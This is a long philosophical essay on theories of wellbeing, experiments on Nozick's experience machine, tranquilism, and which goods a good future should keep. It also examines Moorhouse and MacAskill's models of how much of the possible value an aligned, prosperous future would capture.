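### Three remedies for boredom

Suppose Marta, who took up sailing after a career as a cleaner, is now 900 and bored with sailing. She could look for something new, forget part of what she has done, or have a machine remove her capacity for boredom. Theories of wellbeing differ on what she would lose by choosing each of these.

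| | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective-list theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| More novelty | Uses effort and resources that might produce pleasure more directly | Bad for her if she wants to keep the life she has | Leaves less time for old friends and for mastering one thing |
| Forgetting | Removes the pleasure of looking back | Bad for her if she wants to remember | Removes knowledge and part of what she shares with her friends |
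| Removing boredom | Costs little if she still finds the best pleasures | Bad for her if she doesn't want to be content with repetition | May end her learning and achievement |

Novelty has the smallest drawbacks across the three theories, but it may run out. If Yudkowsky is right about complex novelty, Marta's mind has to keep growing for her to keep finding new things, which brings back Williams's worry about change. Someone with a mind ten times larger might find plenty to do but have no interest in sailing with Piotr.

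Forgetting could make familiar things new again. Greene begins with lines by T. S. Eliot about explorers who return to where they started and "know the place for the first time". Marta could do this literally if she forgot the coast where she learned to sail. An ordinary brain would presumably forget a lot over 900 years anyway. If she could choose what to forget, she might keep her skills and her friends and lose only the plots of detective novels, which would make her life almost no worse on any of the theories.

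The drawback grows with the amount she forgets. If she erased everything every eighty years, her 1,400 years would amount to about seventeen ordinary lives in a row, and it is hard to see why she should want them more than she wants seventeen other people to live them. A hedonist needn't mind, because the total pleasure is the same. On an objective-list theory, rediscovering something she once knew may also count for less than first discovering it. On a desire theory, the loss depends on what she wanted. If she wanted to sail round the world, she has still done it even if she forgets, but she has lost something if she also wanted to be able to look back on it.

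A hedonist seems to have the least reason to object to removing boredom, but people also look for something better because they are bored. Without boredom, Marta might spend centuries mildly content at anchor and never find a greater pleasure, unless a machine did the looking for her. A desire theorist has to decide which of her desires count. At 900 she may hate the idea of becoming someone who is happy to watch the same tide forever, but once her boredom is removed she might want nothing else.

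On an objective-list theory, it matters whether she was right to be bored. If she was bored because she was depressed, treating the boredom would benefit her by helping her enjoy the many good things still open to her. But if she had used up everything worthwhile, the treatment would only stop her from minding.

She could at least try the remedies in order of how easy they are to undo. She can give up a new hobby whenever she likes, and if she stores her memories before erasing them, she can get them back. A machine might be able to restore her capacity for boredom just as easily, but once she is content with everything, she may never have a reason to ask.

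## Whether enjoyment is enough, and which other goods to keep

If a machine removed Marta's boredom, she might enjoy every day she had left, and a hedonist would want nothing more for her. Most other people would also care what she was enjoying and whether any of it was real.

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick built an argument on that reaction. He asked readers to imagine an experience machine that could give them any experience they wanted while they floated in a tank. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* prefers his 1989 version, in which friendly beings from another galaxy offer the machine to everyone. It can make you feel that you are writing a great poem, or loving someone who loves you. You choose a program for the rest of your life, and once inside you forget that you chose it. Other people can have machines too, so nobody needs you to stay behind.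 In the 1974 version, users came out every two years to pick new experiences. In a later experiment that tested this version, 9 per cent of those who refused the machine said that coming out would be depressing.

Nozick thought people would refuse because they want to do things, not just experience doing them, and because they want to be a certain sort of person. *Happiness, Psychology, and Degrees of Realism* quotes him calling someone who has long floated in the tank "an indeterminate blob", neither brave nor kind. As the Rotman Institute of Philosophy explains, the machine also limits people to what human designers have thought of, whereas the real world could surprise them.

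If good experience were all that made a life go well, a life in Nozick's experience machine would be better than any other. Most people say they would refuse to enter it, and Nozick's followers think the best explanation is that something besides experience is good for us. This argument persuaded nearly everyone in the field for decades. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, which cover 1,642 philosophers, 77 per cent would not enter the machine and 13 per cent would. But the argument fails if people refuse for some other reason.

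### Testing the machine

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put Nozick's original offer to 79 first-year students, and 84 per cent refused. About a third of the refusers ignored the terms of the offer, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. Philosophers seem to make such mistakes as often as anyone else, since Löhr (2018) found them in 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of the laypeople.

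People may also refuse because they dislike change. Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this by reversing the story. A stranger tells you that, because of a mix-up, your whole life so far has taken place inside a machine, and you can stay or leave. De Brigard told one group of students nothing about their real lives, another that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

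This version has the opposite fault, because the machine is now what people are used to. Weijers therefore invented Boris, a stranger who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. Boris must permanently choose the machine or reality, and he will forget having chosen. Participants say which would be best for Boris, ignoring effects on anyone else.

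Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, kept Boris but made his two possible lives equally happy. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, went back to asking people about themselves, with a machine far more enjoyable than ordinary life. He told one group that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own and would never be in contact with them again, whatever the group members decided.

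The results for De Brigard's students are those that The Chronicle of Higher Education reported.

| Version | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's offer (Weijers) | 79 students | 16% |
| Already inside, real life unknown (De Brigard) | 24 students | 46% |
| Already inside, real life in prison (De Brigard) | 24 students | 87% |
| Already inside, real life rich in Monaco (De Brigard) | 24 students | 50% |
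| Boris, machine much more enjoyable (Weijers) | about 80 students | 55% |
| Boris, both lives equally happy (Rowland) | 81 online workers | 10% |
| A more enjoyable life for oneself (Weijers) | 140 online workers | 42% |
| The same, with family and friends in their own machines (Weijers) | 101 online workers | 68% |

De Brigard's students did not overwhelmingly choose reality, even when their real lives included a fortune and a sea view. His groups were so small, though, that one student changing her mind would move a result by four percentage points. The most repeated figure is that 13 per cent chose to leave the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as the result for the reversed story in general, but it comes only from the students whose alternative to the machine was a prison cell.

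*Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, an earlier article by Weijers, argued that the best explanation for refusing Nozick's experience machine was an irrational attachment to the way things are. His later results make that claim look too strong. Tidying up Nozick's story raised acceptance by 16 points. Asking about a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and giving the stranger a life already divided between the machine and reality added another 12. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken the attachment to one's present life, but only the last step changes which option is familiar, and it accounts for less than a third of the shift.

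The Boris result also doesn't show that people who would send him to the machine are hedonists. They may think that living in reality is good for him but that great pleasure is better. Rowland's version removes the difference in pleasure, and 73 of his 81 participants chose reality. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box by accident or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses the study because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. That seems harsh, since Rowland asked everyone to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference.

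A better objection is that when the two lives are equally happy, a person who chooses reality gives up no happiness. Even someone who was 99 per cent sure that only pleasure matters would choose it, in case reality matters too. So Rowland's figure is good evidence that people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much.

Some of that weight probably reflects people's attachment to others. Acceptance rose from 42 to 68 per cent when participants learned that they had lost their families either way. People evidently value reality much less when nobody they love is in it. This may also explain why half the students turned down Monaco, where they would have known no one.

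More recent work suggests that how a life feels matters most, but isn't all that matters. Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, found that whether people call someone "happy", "doing well" or living a "good life" depends far more on the person's state of mind than on outside conditions. Masur, Leiter and colleagues (2024), in *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, found that ordinary people count happiness, satisfied desires and good objective conditions as parts of wellbeing. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still thinks that psychological biases explain much of people's refusal to enter Nozick's tanks, and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But Second Life users meet one another there, which people in the tanks can't do.

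A fairly modest version of Nozick's argument survives. Most people think that living in reality makes a life better, though many would give it up for enough pleasure. A hedonist can reply that even this preference is partly moral. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer point out that a real novelist gives something to her readers, while someone deluded into thinking she is a novelist doesn't. We may therefore be praising the real novelist's contribution rather than judging her wellbeing. This is a fair defence of hedonism as a theory of wellbeing, but it matters less when deciding what a good future should contain, because we have reason to want the novels too.

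### Whether more pleasure adds anything for the contented

Nozick doubted that pleasure is all that matters. Tranquilism, a view that Lukas Gloor named in a 2017 essay, denies that extra pleasure is worth having for someone who is already content. It has older relatives in Buddhism and in Epicurus, who held that pleasure reaches its limit once pain has gone. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A moment is bad for someone when, in that moment, she craves for it to be different. Pain, boredom and longing all involve such a craving.
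2. If she has no craving, nothing is wrong with the moment from her point of view.
3. Pleasure seems good because it usually drives cravings out.
4. So if she has no craving to begin with, more pleasure doesn't make the moment any better for her.

Tranquilists think an experience is flawless if the person having it doesn't want it to change. If Piotr is lying in a hammock after lunch, wanting nothing, then on this view a machine that made him feel a hundred times better would not improve his experience. Dreamless sleep would also be as good as ecstasy. If tranquilists are right, common-sense utopia may already be as good as experience gets, provided its people really are content, and the bliss that Bostrom and Pearce describe would add nothing to it.

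Tranquilists can accept that pleasure can be more than relief. They can agree, for example, that a contented man who turns a corner and hears someone singing feels something new and delightful. They only deny that he was worse off before he heard it.

The last step is the weak point. Piotr's lack of complaint shows that he doesn't mind his situation, but it could still be better. A child who has never heard music doesn't miss it either. Piotr might even think calmly that a concert would be better than the hammock, and go. A tranquilist could say that he must have felt a faint craving, but then "craving" covers every preference, including ones that don't bother anybody. Or she could say that Piotr has a goal that isn't about how his moments feel, but that wouldn't explain why he should choose the concert for its pleasure.

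The research on wanting and liking strengthens the reply. If the two depend on partly separate brain systems, a person's liking could rise greatly while her wanting stayed low. She would then feel better than before, and tranquilists would have to insist that this difference was worth nothing.

Tranquilism also implies that, judged only by experience, a thousand years of unconsciousness is better than a thousand years of joy that include one stubbed toe, because the stubbed toe is the only thing in either that anybody minds. Most people would choose the joy and accept the stubbed toe. Tranquilists can attribute this preference to fear of death or attachment to plans, but it persists when we imagine choosing for a stranger who has no plans.

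A person can reject tranquilism and still think that relieving agony is far more urgent than making contented people ecstatic. This weaker view affects how much suffering a good future could include. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a society that lets some suffering continue out of respect for people's autonomy. That policy sounds decent, but it could be a terrible mistake if suffering weighs extremely heavily.

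### Goods besides pleasure

If enjoyment may not be the only good, we need a way to find any others. One way is to imagine a future in which people live long, comfortable and very enjoyable lives that lack just one other possible good, and ask whether anything valuable is missing. The answers are intuitions, so they will be subject to some of the same errors as our intuitions about the experience machine.

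One good that the future might keep is contact with reality. If everyone lived together in one vast simulation and knew it, they could still have friends, write operas and study the physics of the world outside, but they would never have touched anything that someone didn't design. The best reason to think they would have lost something is Nozick's point that reality can surprise us. A real beach can contain a creature that no designer would have thought of. The Rotman Institute of Philosophy describes one way to express the loss, an "illusion cost", which is the amount by which a simulated meal is worth less than an identical real one. For these people the loss looks small. Nozick's tank seems so much worse because the people in it are also deceived and cut off from everyone they know.

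People admire achievement and want it for those they love, even when it brings little pleasure. A father may watch his daughter spend four mostly miserable years writing a thesis and be very glad that she didn't give up. In a future without achievement, people would be affectionate and well read but would never attempt anything they might fail at. They might not have written a new book for six hundred years. People who no longer had useful work could still achieve things through games and challenges they chose.

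The case for knowledge is that people often want the truth even when it will hurt them and change nothing. A woman may want to know exactly how her brother died. In one possible future, people sail well by instinct and love one another, but have never wondered what the stars are, though machines could tell them. Many would find this future stunted, though less disturbing than a life with a secretly unfaithful spouse. Hardly anyone thinks that knowing the number of bricks in Birmingham makes a life better, so perhaps knowledge matters most when it concerns one's own life or the largest questions.

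Loving someone means caring how she is, so a perfect imitation of her can't give you what you want, even if you never detect it. This is the best reason to count love and friendship as more than sources of pleasure. Suppose each person lives alone on a planet, where she composes and explores, and sends her work to the others, who admire it. If one of these people died, a billion others would regret losing her symphonies, but nobody would miss her. Weijers's results about family and friends suggest that many people would find the loss of love and friendship the hardest to accept.

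Autonomy is hard to defend when people have excellent advisers. The usual argument for letting people run their own lives is that they know their lives best, but an aligned AI might know them better. Another argument is that a life should belong to the person living it, so it matters whether she chose it, as well as whether she likes it. A future without autonomy could, for example, give someone the job, husband and breakfast she would have picked, without ever asking her.

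A milder version appears in B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, whose characters work about four hours a day, choose where to work, and spend the rest of their time on music, chess and tennis. They also follow a code of self-control, supervised by counsellors, and thanking anyone is taboo. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Karnofsky grants that nearly every sentence in a summary of the book sounds like an improvement, but he can't help picturing fake smiles and "a vague, ominous pressure not to complain".

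G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that beauty has value even if nobody sees it. He asked readers to compare a beautiful world with an ugly one, neither of which anyone would ever see, and thought it better that the beautiful one exist. Many people have no such preference, so lists of objective goods usually include the appreciation of beauty instead. Suppose people live happily in windowless concrete buildings because someone altered them not to mind. They are clever and kind, but they have never stopped to look at anything. If their lives seem to lack something, that is a reason to count the appreciation of beauty as a good in addition to enjoyment, intelligence and kindness.

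The last two goods belong to a world rather than to any one life. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future made up almost entirely of identical lives, each as good as possible. Every person in it could have love, knowledge and freedom, and lack nothing in her own life. If variety matters in itself, such a future has lost almost all the value it could have had. The best reason to think variety does matter in itself is that a second copy of a great novel adds much less to the world than a different great novel does.

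Unlike a copy of a novel, a copy of a person can enjoy her life, and it isn't obvious that her life is worth less because someone else is living the same one. Variety is also useful in practice because people differ and one way of life won't suit them all, but that reason wouldn't apply if everyone were the same.

Fairness can matter even when everyone has a good life. Suppose some people live eighty good, natural years and others live ten thousand enhanced ones. How this gap came about is a better reason to care about it than the inequality itself. If a few families bought up the treatment, the others have a grievance however pleasant their lives are, but it is hard to see an injustice if everyone had the choice and some preferred eighty years. Equality could also be good in itself, which would make this world seriously flawed. The standard objection is that we could make it equal by shortening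 the long lives, which would benefit nobody.

The three theories of wellbeing treat these goods differently. An end is good for a person in itself, while a means is good only because it leads to something else.

| Good | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective-list theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with reality | Means, and one that a good illusion could replace | End for those who want it for itself | End on some lists |
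| Achievement | Means, through absorption and pride | End for those who want it for itself | End |
| Knowledge | Means, though the truth can hurt | End for those who want it for itself | End |
| Love and friendship | Means, and a powerful one | End for those who want it for itself | End |
| Autonomy | Means, since most people hate being managed | End for those who want it for itself | End on many lists |
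| Beauty | Means, through the pleasure of looking | End for those who want it for itself | End, when someone appreciates it |
| Variety among lives (good of a world) | Means, because different things please different people | Means, because people want different lives | Not part of anyone's wellbeing, though it may help people find other goods |
| Fairness (good of a world) | Means, by preventing resentment | Means, or an end for those who want a fair world | Usually not part of anyone's wellbeing |

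A hedonist can therefore welcome everything in the table, but only until something else produces more pleasure. Under desire theory, each good benefits only the people who want it, so the minority who would happily enter the experience machine would be better off inside. Someone who holds any of the three theories can still think that variety or fairness makes a world better, because a theory of wellbeing covers only what is good for individuals.

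### Which utopias people like

Philosophers' lists may reflect what appeals to philosophers. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, looked for social scientists who had studied which utopias people want. The only relevant field he could find was a branch of literary criticism, so he ran his own survey. He recruited several hundred people through Positly, a website that finds participants for studies, and asked them to rate descriptions of utopias on a five-point scale. He took some descriptions from existing books and wrote others himself.

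None of the utopias averaged as much as 4. The most popular offered extensive freedom, with people able to do whatever they want as long as they don't interfere with anyone else. They can buy or sell anything and choose how to educate their children, and technology has made everyone rich enough to afford what they want. A utopia built around government "performed horribly". Karnofsky had not expected this, because the people he surveyed were overwhelmingly on the political left.

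Single features scored much higher than whole societies. Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes, reports averages of 4.5 or more for "no one goes hungry", the absence of violent conflict, and the absence of discrimination by race or gender. Each of these is the absence of something bad, so people apparently agree on which evils to remove, but much less on what should replace them.

This result doesn't show that people value freedom most. The winning description also says that everyone feels happy and fulfilled, has strong friendships and enjoys each day, and people could have voted for it because of any of these. Its vagueness is another advantage, since a promise of freedom lets each reader imagine a life she already likes. Karnofsky thinks detailed utopias sound dull because they lack conflict, homogeneous because one way of life never suits everybody, and alien because they leave out familiar things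 that people value without being able to name them.

The ratings measure how appealing a paragraph sounds, which may differ greatly from how appealing it would be to live in the society described. Still, even the most popular design left many people lukewarm, which is a reason to be wary of designing one way of life for everybody.

### Whether to keep human values

Almost every good in the table matters to people partly because of the kind of animal they are. Creatures that had never lived in groups might not value friendship. Future people could change what they care about, and artificial minds might never have cared about the same things, which raises the question of whether anyone should try to preserve human values.

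Moorhouse and MacAskill describe how those values could disappear without anyone behaving badly. Suppose a society gives digital beings full rights, including the vote. Their population grows much faster than the human one, so they soon hold most of the votes and decide how nearly everything works. If human values have some distinctive importance, fair elections could then lead to the loss of almost everything worthwhile.

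The obvious reply is that human values have included dreadful ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishments. Often even the victims didn't see that these were wrong. If people in 1700 had preserved their values forever, they would have preserved their acceptance of these practices too.

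Defenders of human values can answer that they want to keep the good ones, such as love and curiosity, but then those values are worth keeping because they are good, not because they are human. If friendship is good regardless of who cares about it, a digital mind with real friends preserves everything that matters. If friendship is good only because we care about it, whatever digital minds care about is presumably good for them in the same way, and it's unclear why our preferences should override theirs.

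On the other side of this dilemma, people have to act on the values they have, since there is no neutral position from which to choose. They also care about particular things, not only types of thing. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we have reason to preserve something valuable that exists, even if we could replace it with something slightly better. A family that sings the same song every New Year's Eve wouldn't swap it for a better one. Humanity might reasonably feel the same way about music as a whole.

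Karnofsky is fairly relaxed about change, provided it comes in small steps and people can choose differently. His example is sex, which many people now treat about as casually as the characters in *Brave New World* do. An earlier generation would have been appalled, but people who want to be monogamous generally still can be, and he thinks the changes have done more good than harm. Someone from three centuries ago who lived through every step might feel all right about the present.

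Small steps make change easier to bear, but they don't ensure that the change is for the better. A person's standards can shift with each step, and she will then judge the next step by her new standards. A society could drift this way from friendship to pleasant isolation without anyone objecting.

There is good reason to let values change when people learn something, and much less reason to accept a change that happens because one kind of mind copies itself faster than another. Many people turned against slavery because they heard arguments and testimony they couldn't answer. The voters in Moorhouse and MacAskill's example have outnumbered the people who disagree with them without changing anyone's mind.

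People can want human values to survive without wanting every mind to share them. For example, a woman who loves string quartets has good reason to insist that someone keeps playing them, but less reason to force them on a mind that gets nothing from them.

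## How much of the possible gain an aligned future would capture

Moorhouse and MacAskill think humanity will probably miss most of the good it could achieve, even if AI does what people want, nobody goes hungry, and people keep their music, friendships and freedom. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) roughly estimates that humanity's chance of surviving this century is above 80 per cent, but that a surviving civilisation should expect less than a tenth of the value of the best feasible future.

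On those numbers, raising the chance of survival from 80 to 100 per cent would add an expected 2 per cent of the best future's value, because a surviving future is worth only a tenth of the best. Leaving the risk unchanged and making every surviving future as good as the best would add 72 per cent (80 per cent of the missing nine-tenths), which is 36 times as much. MacAskill concedes that the quality of the future is probably harder to influence than survival, and the comparison depends heavily on his estimate of a tenth.

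### Measuring a future by a gamble

Moorhouse and MacAskill measure the value of a future on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. A future has a value of 0.1, for example, if getting it for certain would be exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction.

Suppose Ines compares common-sense utopia with a gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. She judges the gamble better if the chance of the best future is 95 per cent, and worse if it is 70 per cent. If she finds the two equally good at 90 per cent, common-sense utopia is worth 0.9 to her and counts as a near-best future. If it were worth only 0.1, the gamble would be better even with an 11 per cent chance of the best future and an 89 per cent chance of extinction.

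Few people would accept that, and Moorhouse and MacAskill don't claim it is obvious. They add that someone can hope for a gamble and still think it wrong to take. Ines might consider the gamble the better prospect but refuse to risk the lives of billions of people who hadn't agreed to it.

She could also believe that people in the best future would feel a thousand times better than anyone in common-sense utopia, and still settle on 90 per cent. Perhaps she thinks extra joy matters less and less once a life is wonderful, or perhaps she hates the risk of losing everything, and we can't tell which from her answer. So even if we knew how intense pleasure could become, we wouldn't know what share of the possible value common-sense utopia captures.

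### Flaws that the inhabitants might not notice

Moorhouse and MacAskill think people today overlook grave wrongs, as people who accepted slavery did. They point out that people with very different moral views regard the present as deeply flawed. An opponent of abortion counts over 70 million abortions a year, more than a hundred times the number of homicides. An environmentalist sees species disappearing, and a socialist sees extreme inequality and alienated workers. If even one of them is right, a society can lose much of its value because of something most of its members don't mind.

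A rich and peaceful future could have flaws of this kind, such as a mistaken theory of wellbeing. If hedonism is false and people fill the galaxy with happiness machines, the machines won't complain, because their designers made them content. People could also alter their own preferences, or their children's, until they were satisfied with mediocre lives.

Another is the treatment of digital minds. Suppose a firm runs a million digital clerks, each of which works pleasantly for an hour before the firm deletes it. None of them suffers, but they may be far worse off than they could have been. If death is bad in itself, deleting them does harm on an enormous scale, and if owning a being with moral status is wrong, it is wrong even when the being enjoys its work. Giving digital minds full rights is risky too, since they might then outvote humans.

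A third flaw is a ban on the most valuable goods. If a society banned a safe and extraordinary state of mind, few people would miss it, because few would have tried it.

The last two examples count less against common-sense utopia than they first seem to. By definition, its people may do almost anything that harms nobody else, so a ban on harmless joy would violate its own principles. Its digital minds also suffer very little, though they might be owned or short-lived. So these examples mainly show that wealth and broadly liberal laws don't guarantee common-sense utopia. The design of new minds is a more serious problem, because giving people freedom doesn't settle it. Beings who don't exist yet can't choose what to be like, and in a future with advanced AI somebody would have to choose for them repeatedly.

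Moorhouse and MacAskill also suspect that great futures seem closer than they are because people keep resetting their expectations. A man might think his life would be nearly perfect if he paid off his mortgage, then notice his bad back once he has done so. Societies may do the same. This is a reason to distrust the feeling that utopia is within reach, but also the feeling that it is far away, because someone who always finds another flaw may be underrating what she already has.

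### What happens if the goods multiply

A single flaw could ruin a future if its different goods multiply instead of adding up. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with a toy model:

1. A future gets a score between 0 and 1 on each of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety. Every score is equally likely, and the score on one factor has no effect on the others.
2. The value of the future is the product of its scores.
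3. Each score averages ½, so with five factors the average value is (½)⁵, or about 0.03.
4. A future at the 99.9th percentile has a value of about 0.48. Only about 1.6 per cent of futures reach half of that.

This illustration uses the 99.9th percentile, but the paper's formal definition of a best feasible future uses the 99.99th. A future at that percentile has a value of about 0.64. Futures count as mostly great if they reach half that value, about 0.32, and only 0.6 per cent do. A future that scores 0.8 on all five factors just qualifies, but one that is perfect on four factors and scores 0.3 on the fifth does not.

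The share of futures that are mostly great depends heavily on the number of factors. It is about 16 per cent with two factors and less than one in a thousand with ten. Nobody knows how many factors there should be, and splitting happiness into pleasure and the absence of pain would add another. The figure of 0.03 is therefore an illustration rather than an estimate.

Other changes to the model matter just as much. Here are the results for five factors, using the 99.99th percentile.

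| Version of the model | Average value | Futures that are mostly great |
|---|---|---|
| Independent factors, multiplied | 0.03 | 0.6% |
| All factors have the same score | 0.17 | 13% |
| Factors averaged instead of multiplied | 0.50 | 62% |
| Every score between 0.8 and 1 | 0.59 | 95% |
| One factor runs from −1 to 1 | 0 | 0.4% |

Scores would probably rise and fall together to some extent, since a society that thinks carefully about digital minds is likely to think carefully about other things too. But even if the scores were perfectly correlated, most futures would fall well short of the possible gain.

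It is harder to say whether to multiply the factors. Multiplying is clearly right for some pairs. If the value of a population is the number of people times how good their lives are, a trillion worthless lives have no value. Moorhouse and MacAskill think something similar may hold within a life. Someone with a good job, good friends and severe chronic pain may be closer to an ordinary level of wellbeing than to the best. That seems true of pain, but much less true of beauty. A cheerful, much-loved woman who has no ear for music and never looks at a painting is missing something, but it would be absurd to multiply the value of her life by zero. A mixture of multiplying and adding seems more realistic, and it would make mostly-great futures less rare than the original model does.

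The range of the scores matters even more. Spreading scores evenly from 0 to 1 assumes a civilisation that isn't steering towards the best outcome, and Moorhouse and MacAskill deliberately leave such steering out. If people used aligned AI to keep every score above 0.8, about 95 per cent of futures would be mostly great. The original model shows how much harm one neglected factor can do, but we can't use it to estimate how many factors people would neglect.

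One reader of the series objected that scores should be able to fall below zero, because people might spread suffering wildlife across the galaxy or punish wrongdoers with terrible cruelty. If even one factor is as likely to be negative as positive, half of all futures are worse than extinction, and the good and bad futures cancel out on average. Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill left bad futures out to keep the argument focused, and that they don't think such futures are very unlikely.

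Giving suffering extra weight makes the result worse. In unpublished work, MacAskill estimates that suffering should count perhaps four to ten times as much as happiness. At five times, the average future in this version of the model falls to about −0.06. That doesn't show that the real future will be bad, because we have no reason to think good and bad futures are equally likely. MacAskill expects people to miss chances to do good more often than they create something terrible. But a civilisation that becomes more powerful without becoming wiser might do more harm.

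### Whether value keeps growing with size

On a linear view, twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. Classical utilitarianism is roughly linear, since a second planet of happy people adds as much happiness as the first. Anyone who holds such a view should be very hard to satisfy, because Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Common-sense utopia, which they take to occupy only our solar system, would achieve far less.

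Filling the galaxies wouldn't be enough either. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect some uses of matter to produce far more value than nearly all others, as hedonium would if hedonism were true. They cite the reports and surveys of peak experiences in support, though this evidence is uncertain. They add that even a modest suspicion is enough for the argument, since a 10 per cent chance that the best use is a million times better than a typical one makes it at least 100,000 times better on average.

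But on a linear view, a 1 in 100,000 chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is vastly better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people would take this as a sign that something is wrong with linear views, and it is the main reason for considering bounded views, which put a ceiling on value.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a ceiling on value usually doesn't make a good future much easier to reach, and that whether it does depends on what the ceiling applies to.

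Suppose a nonlinear view applies to the value of the whole universe. The universe is probably enormous and may contain a vast number of other civilisations. Humanity could then change the total by only a tiny fraction, and over such a small range the curve is almost straight. The view therefore has the same practical implications as a linear one.

The ceiling could apply instead to the difference that humanity makes. We then have to decide how to combine good and bad things. In one simple formula, an amount of good equal to *x* common-sense utopias has a value of *x*/(*x* + 1). One utopia is worth ½, nine are worth 0.9, and no number of them reaches 1. Suppose people settle all 10²² reachable stars, and everything goes wonderfully except around one star, where life is as bad as common-sense utopia is good.

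- If we apply the formula to the good and the bad separately, the good is worth almost exactly 1 and the bad is worth −½. The total is ½. With two miserable stars it falls to ⅓.
- If we subtract the bad from the good first and then apply the formula, one miserable star makes no noticeable difference, and the total is still almost exactly 1.

The first method is very strict. The world's present wealth is about $400 trillion, and one part in 10²² of that is roughly four millionths of a cent. Only the second method makes a mostly-great future easy to reach.

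Moorhouse and MacAskill think the second method has serious problems. Suppose a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel out some number of happy galaxies. Adding a common-sense utopia around one more star would then turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. If there is also no limit to how bad things can get, a small risk of a horrible future could outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one, and extinction might look better than taking that gamble.

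They conclude that only a narrow kind of moral view makes a great future easy to reach, and that this kind isn't very plausible. They argue the first claim well, but the second is less convincing because every view here has consequences that are hard to accept. Someone with a linear view has to prefer the 1 in 100,000 gamble, and someone who counts good and bad separately has to let a couple of miserable stars spoil 10²² good ones. The exactly balanced galaxies may be the easiest consequence to accept, since such a balance would hardly ever occur.

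Someone who is unsure which view is right could average them. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on a linear view and 0.8 on each of two bounded views. Weighting the three views equally gives it a value of 0.53, just enough to count as mostly great.

That calculation assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that this method seems to give an absurd result in a historical case. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, people should then have given linear views less than a billionth of their previous weight. Moorhouse and MacAskill find other methods more plausible, which give linear views more influence and would make common-sense utopia look worse,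 but they don't draw a strong conclusion. Different methods lead to opposite choices between a safe future and a riskier, more ambitious one.

### The case that freedom and plenty are nearly enough

Moorhouse and MacAskill use "easygoing liberalism" for the view that common-sense utopia is already at least mostly great. They mostly argue against this view, but one could defend it at greater length than they do.

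The central idea of common-sense utopia is that people should be able to live the lives they want. Once they can, it is unclear what they have failed to achieve. A critic who wishes they had chosen more bliss or more philosophy is measuring their lives against his own preferences. They also aren't confined to familiar kinds of happiness, since anyone who wants a larger mind or one of Pearce's gradients of bliss can have it, as long as nobody else gets hurt. So the people who care most about such gains could get them, while those who don't care for them could stay as they are.

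Present evils may also be a poor guide to a world of plenty. Most people who buy cheap chicken have no wish to make chickens suffer. If machines could make better, cheaper meat without animals, most of that suffering would end even if nobody's moral views changed. The world might be like a woman who has a happy marriage and a job she likes but is in constant pain. Her life is far from ideal, but one good treatment could bring it close.

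On a linear view, most of what common-sense utopia lacks is the additional people who could have lived in the galaxies it leaves empty. Many philosophers and most ordinary people doubt that we wrong anyone by failing to create them. Even if common-sense utopia had achieved less than a billionth of its potential, its citizens could reasonably reply that no identifiable person was worse off as a result.

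Finally, people's judgments about gambles count as evidence. Hardly anyone would think a 10 per cent chance of the best future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction was better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. When a moral theory conflicts with a judgment that firm and widespread, the theory often needs to change.

Moorhouse and MacAskill answer the last point by doubting our intuitions about very large numbers. In studies of charitable giving, people often offer about as much to help a few as to help many, so they may also underestimate how much larger the best future could be. This is a fair reason for caution, but it doesn't show which way to correct the judgment. Someone may understand that the best future contains a billion times as many people and still think that a chance of it doesn't justify the risk of extinction.

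Easygoing liberalism is strongest as an account of what existing people are owed. A desire theorist who sees no value in creating extra people could reasonably believe that common-sense utopia captures nearly all of the possible gain. Easygoing liberalism is less convincing when it assumes that people can want what would be best for them. Someone who has never experienced a great joy may turn it down out of habit, and a hedonist would count that as a loss. A free society will also create new minds, and respecting everyone's choices does little to settle what kind it should create or how many.

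### When a small fraction is still a wonderful world

Even if common-sense utopia is worth only a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible future, it could still be wildly better than the present, and all the joy and discovery in it would be real. Similarly, a hundred-thousandth of ten trillion dollars is still a hundred million dollars. Moorhouse has since granted that measuring a future's value as a fraction of the best feasible one can give the wrong impression.

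We can also infer very little about individual lives from this fraction. Suppose a linear view is true, the best future fills 10²² star systems, and each gram of matter there produces a hundred times as much happiness as in common-sense utopia. Common-sense utopia then has one part in 10²⁴ of the possible value. Nearly all of that gap comes from the best future's greater size. The remaining factor of 100 might come from happier people or from more people in the same space. Even if it all came from happier people, a citizen of common-sense utopia would be missing a life a hundred times as good as hers, which is a large loss but far smaller than a factor of 10²⁴.

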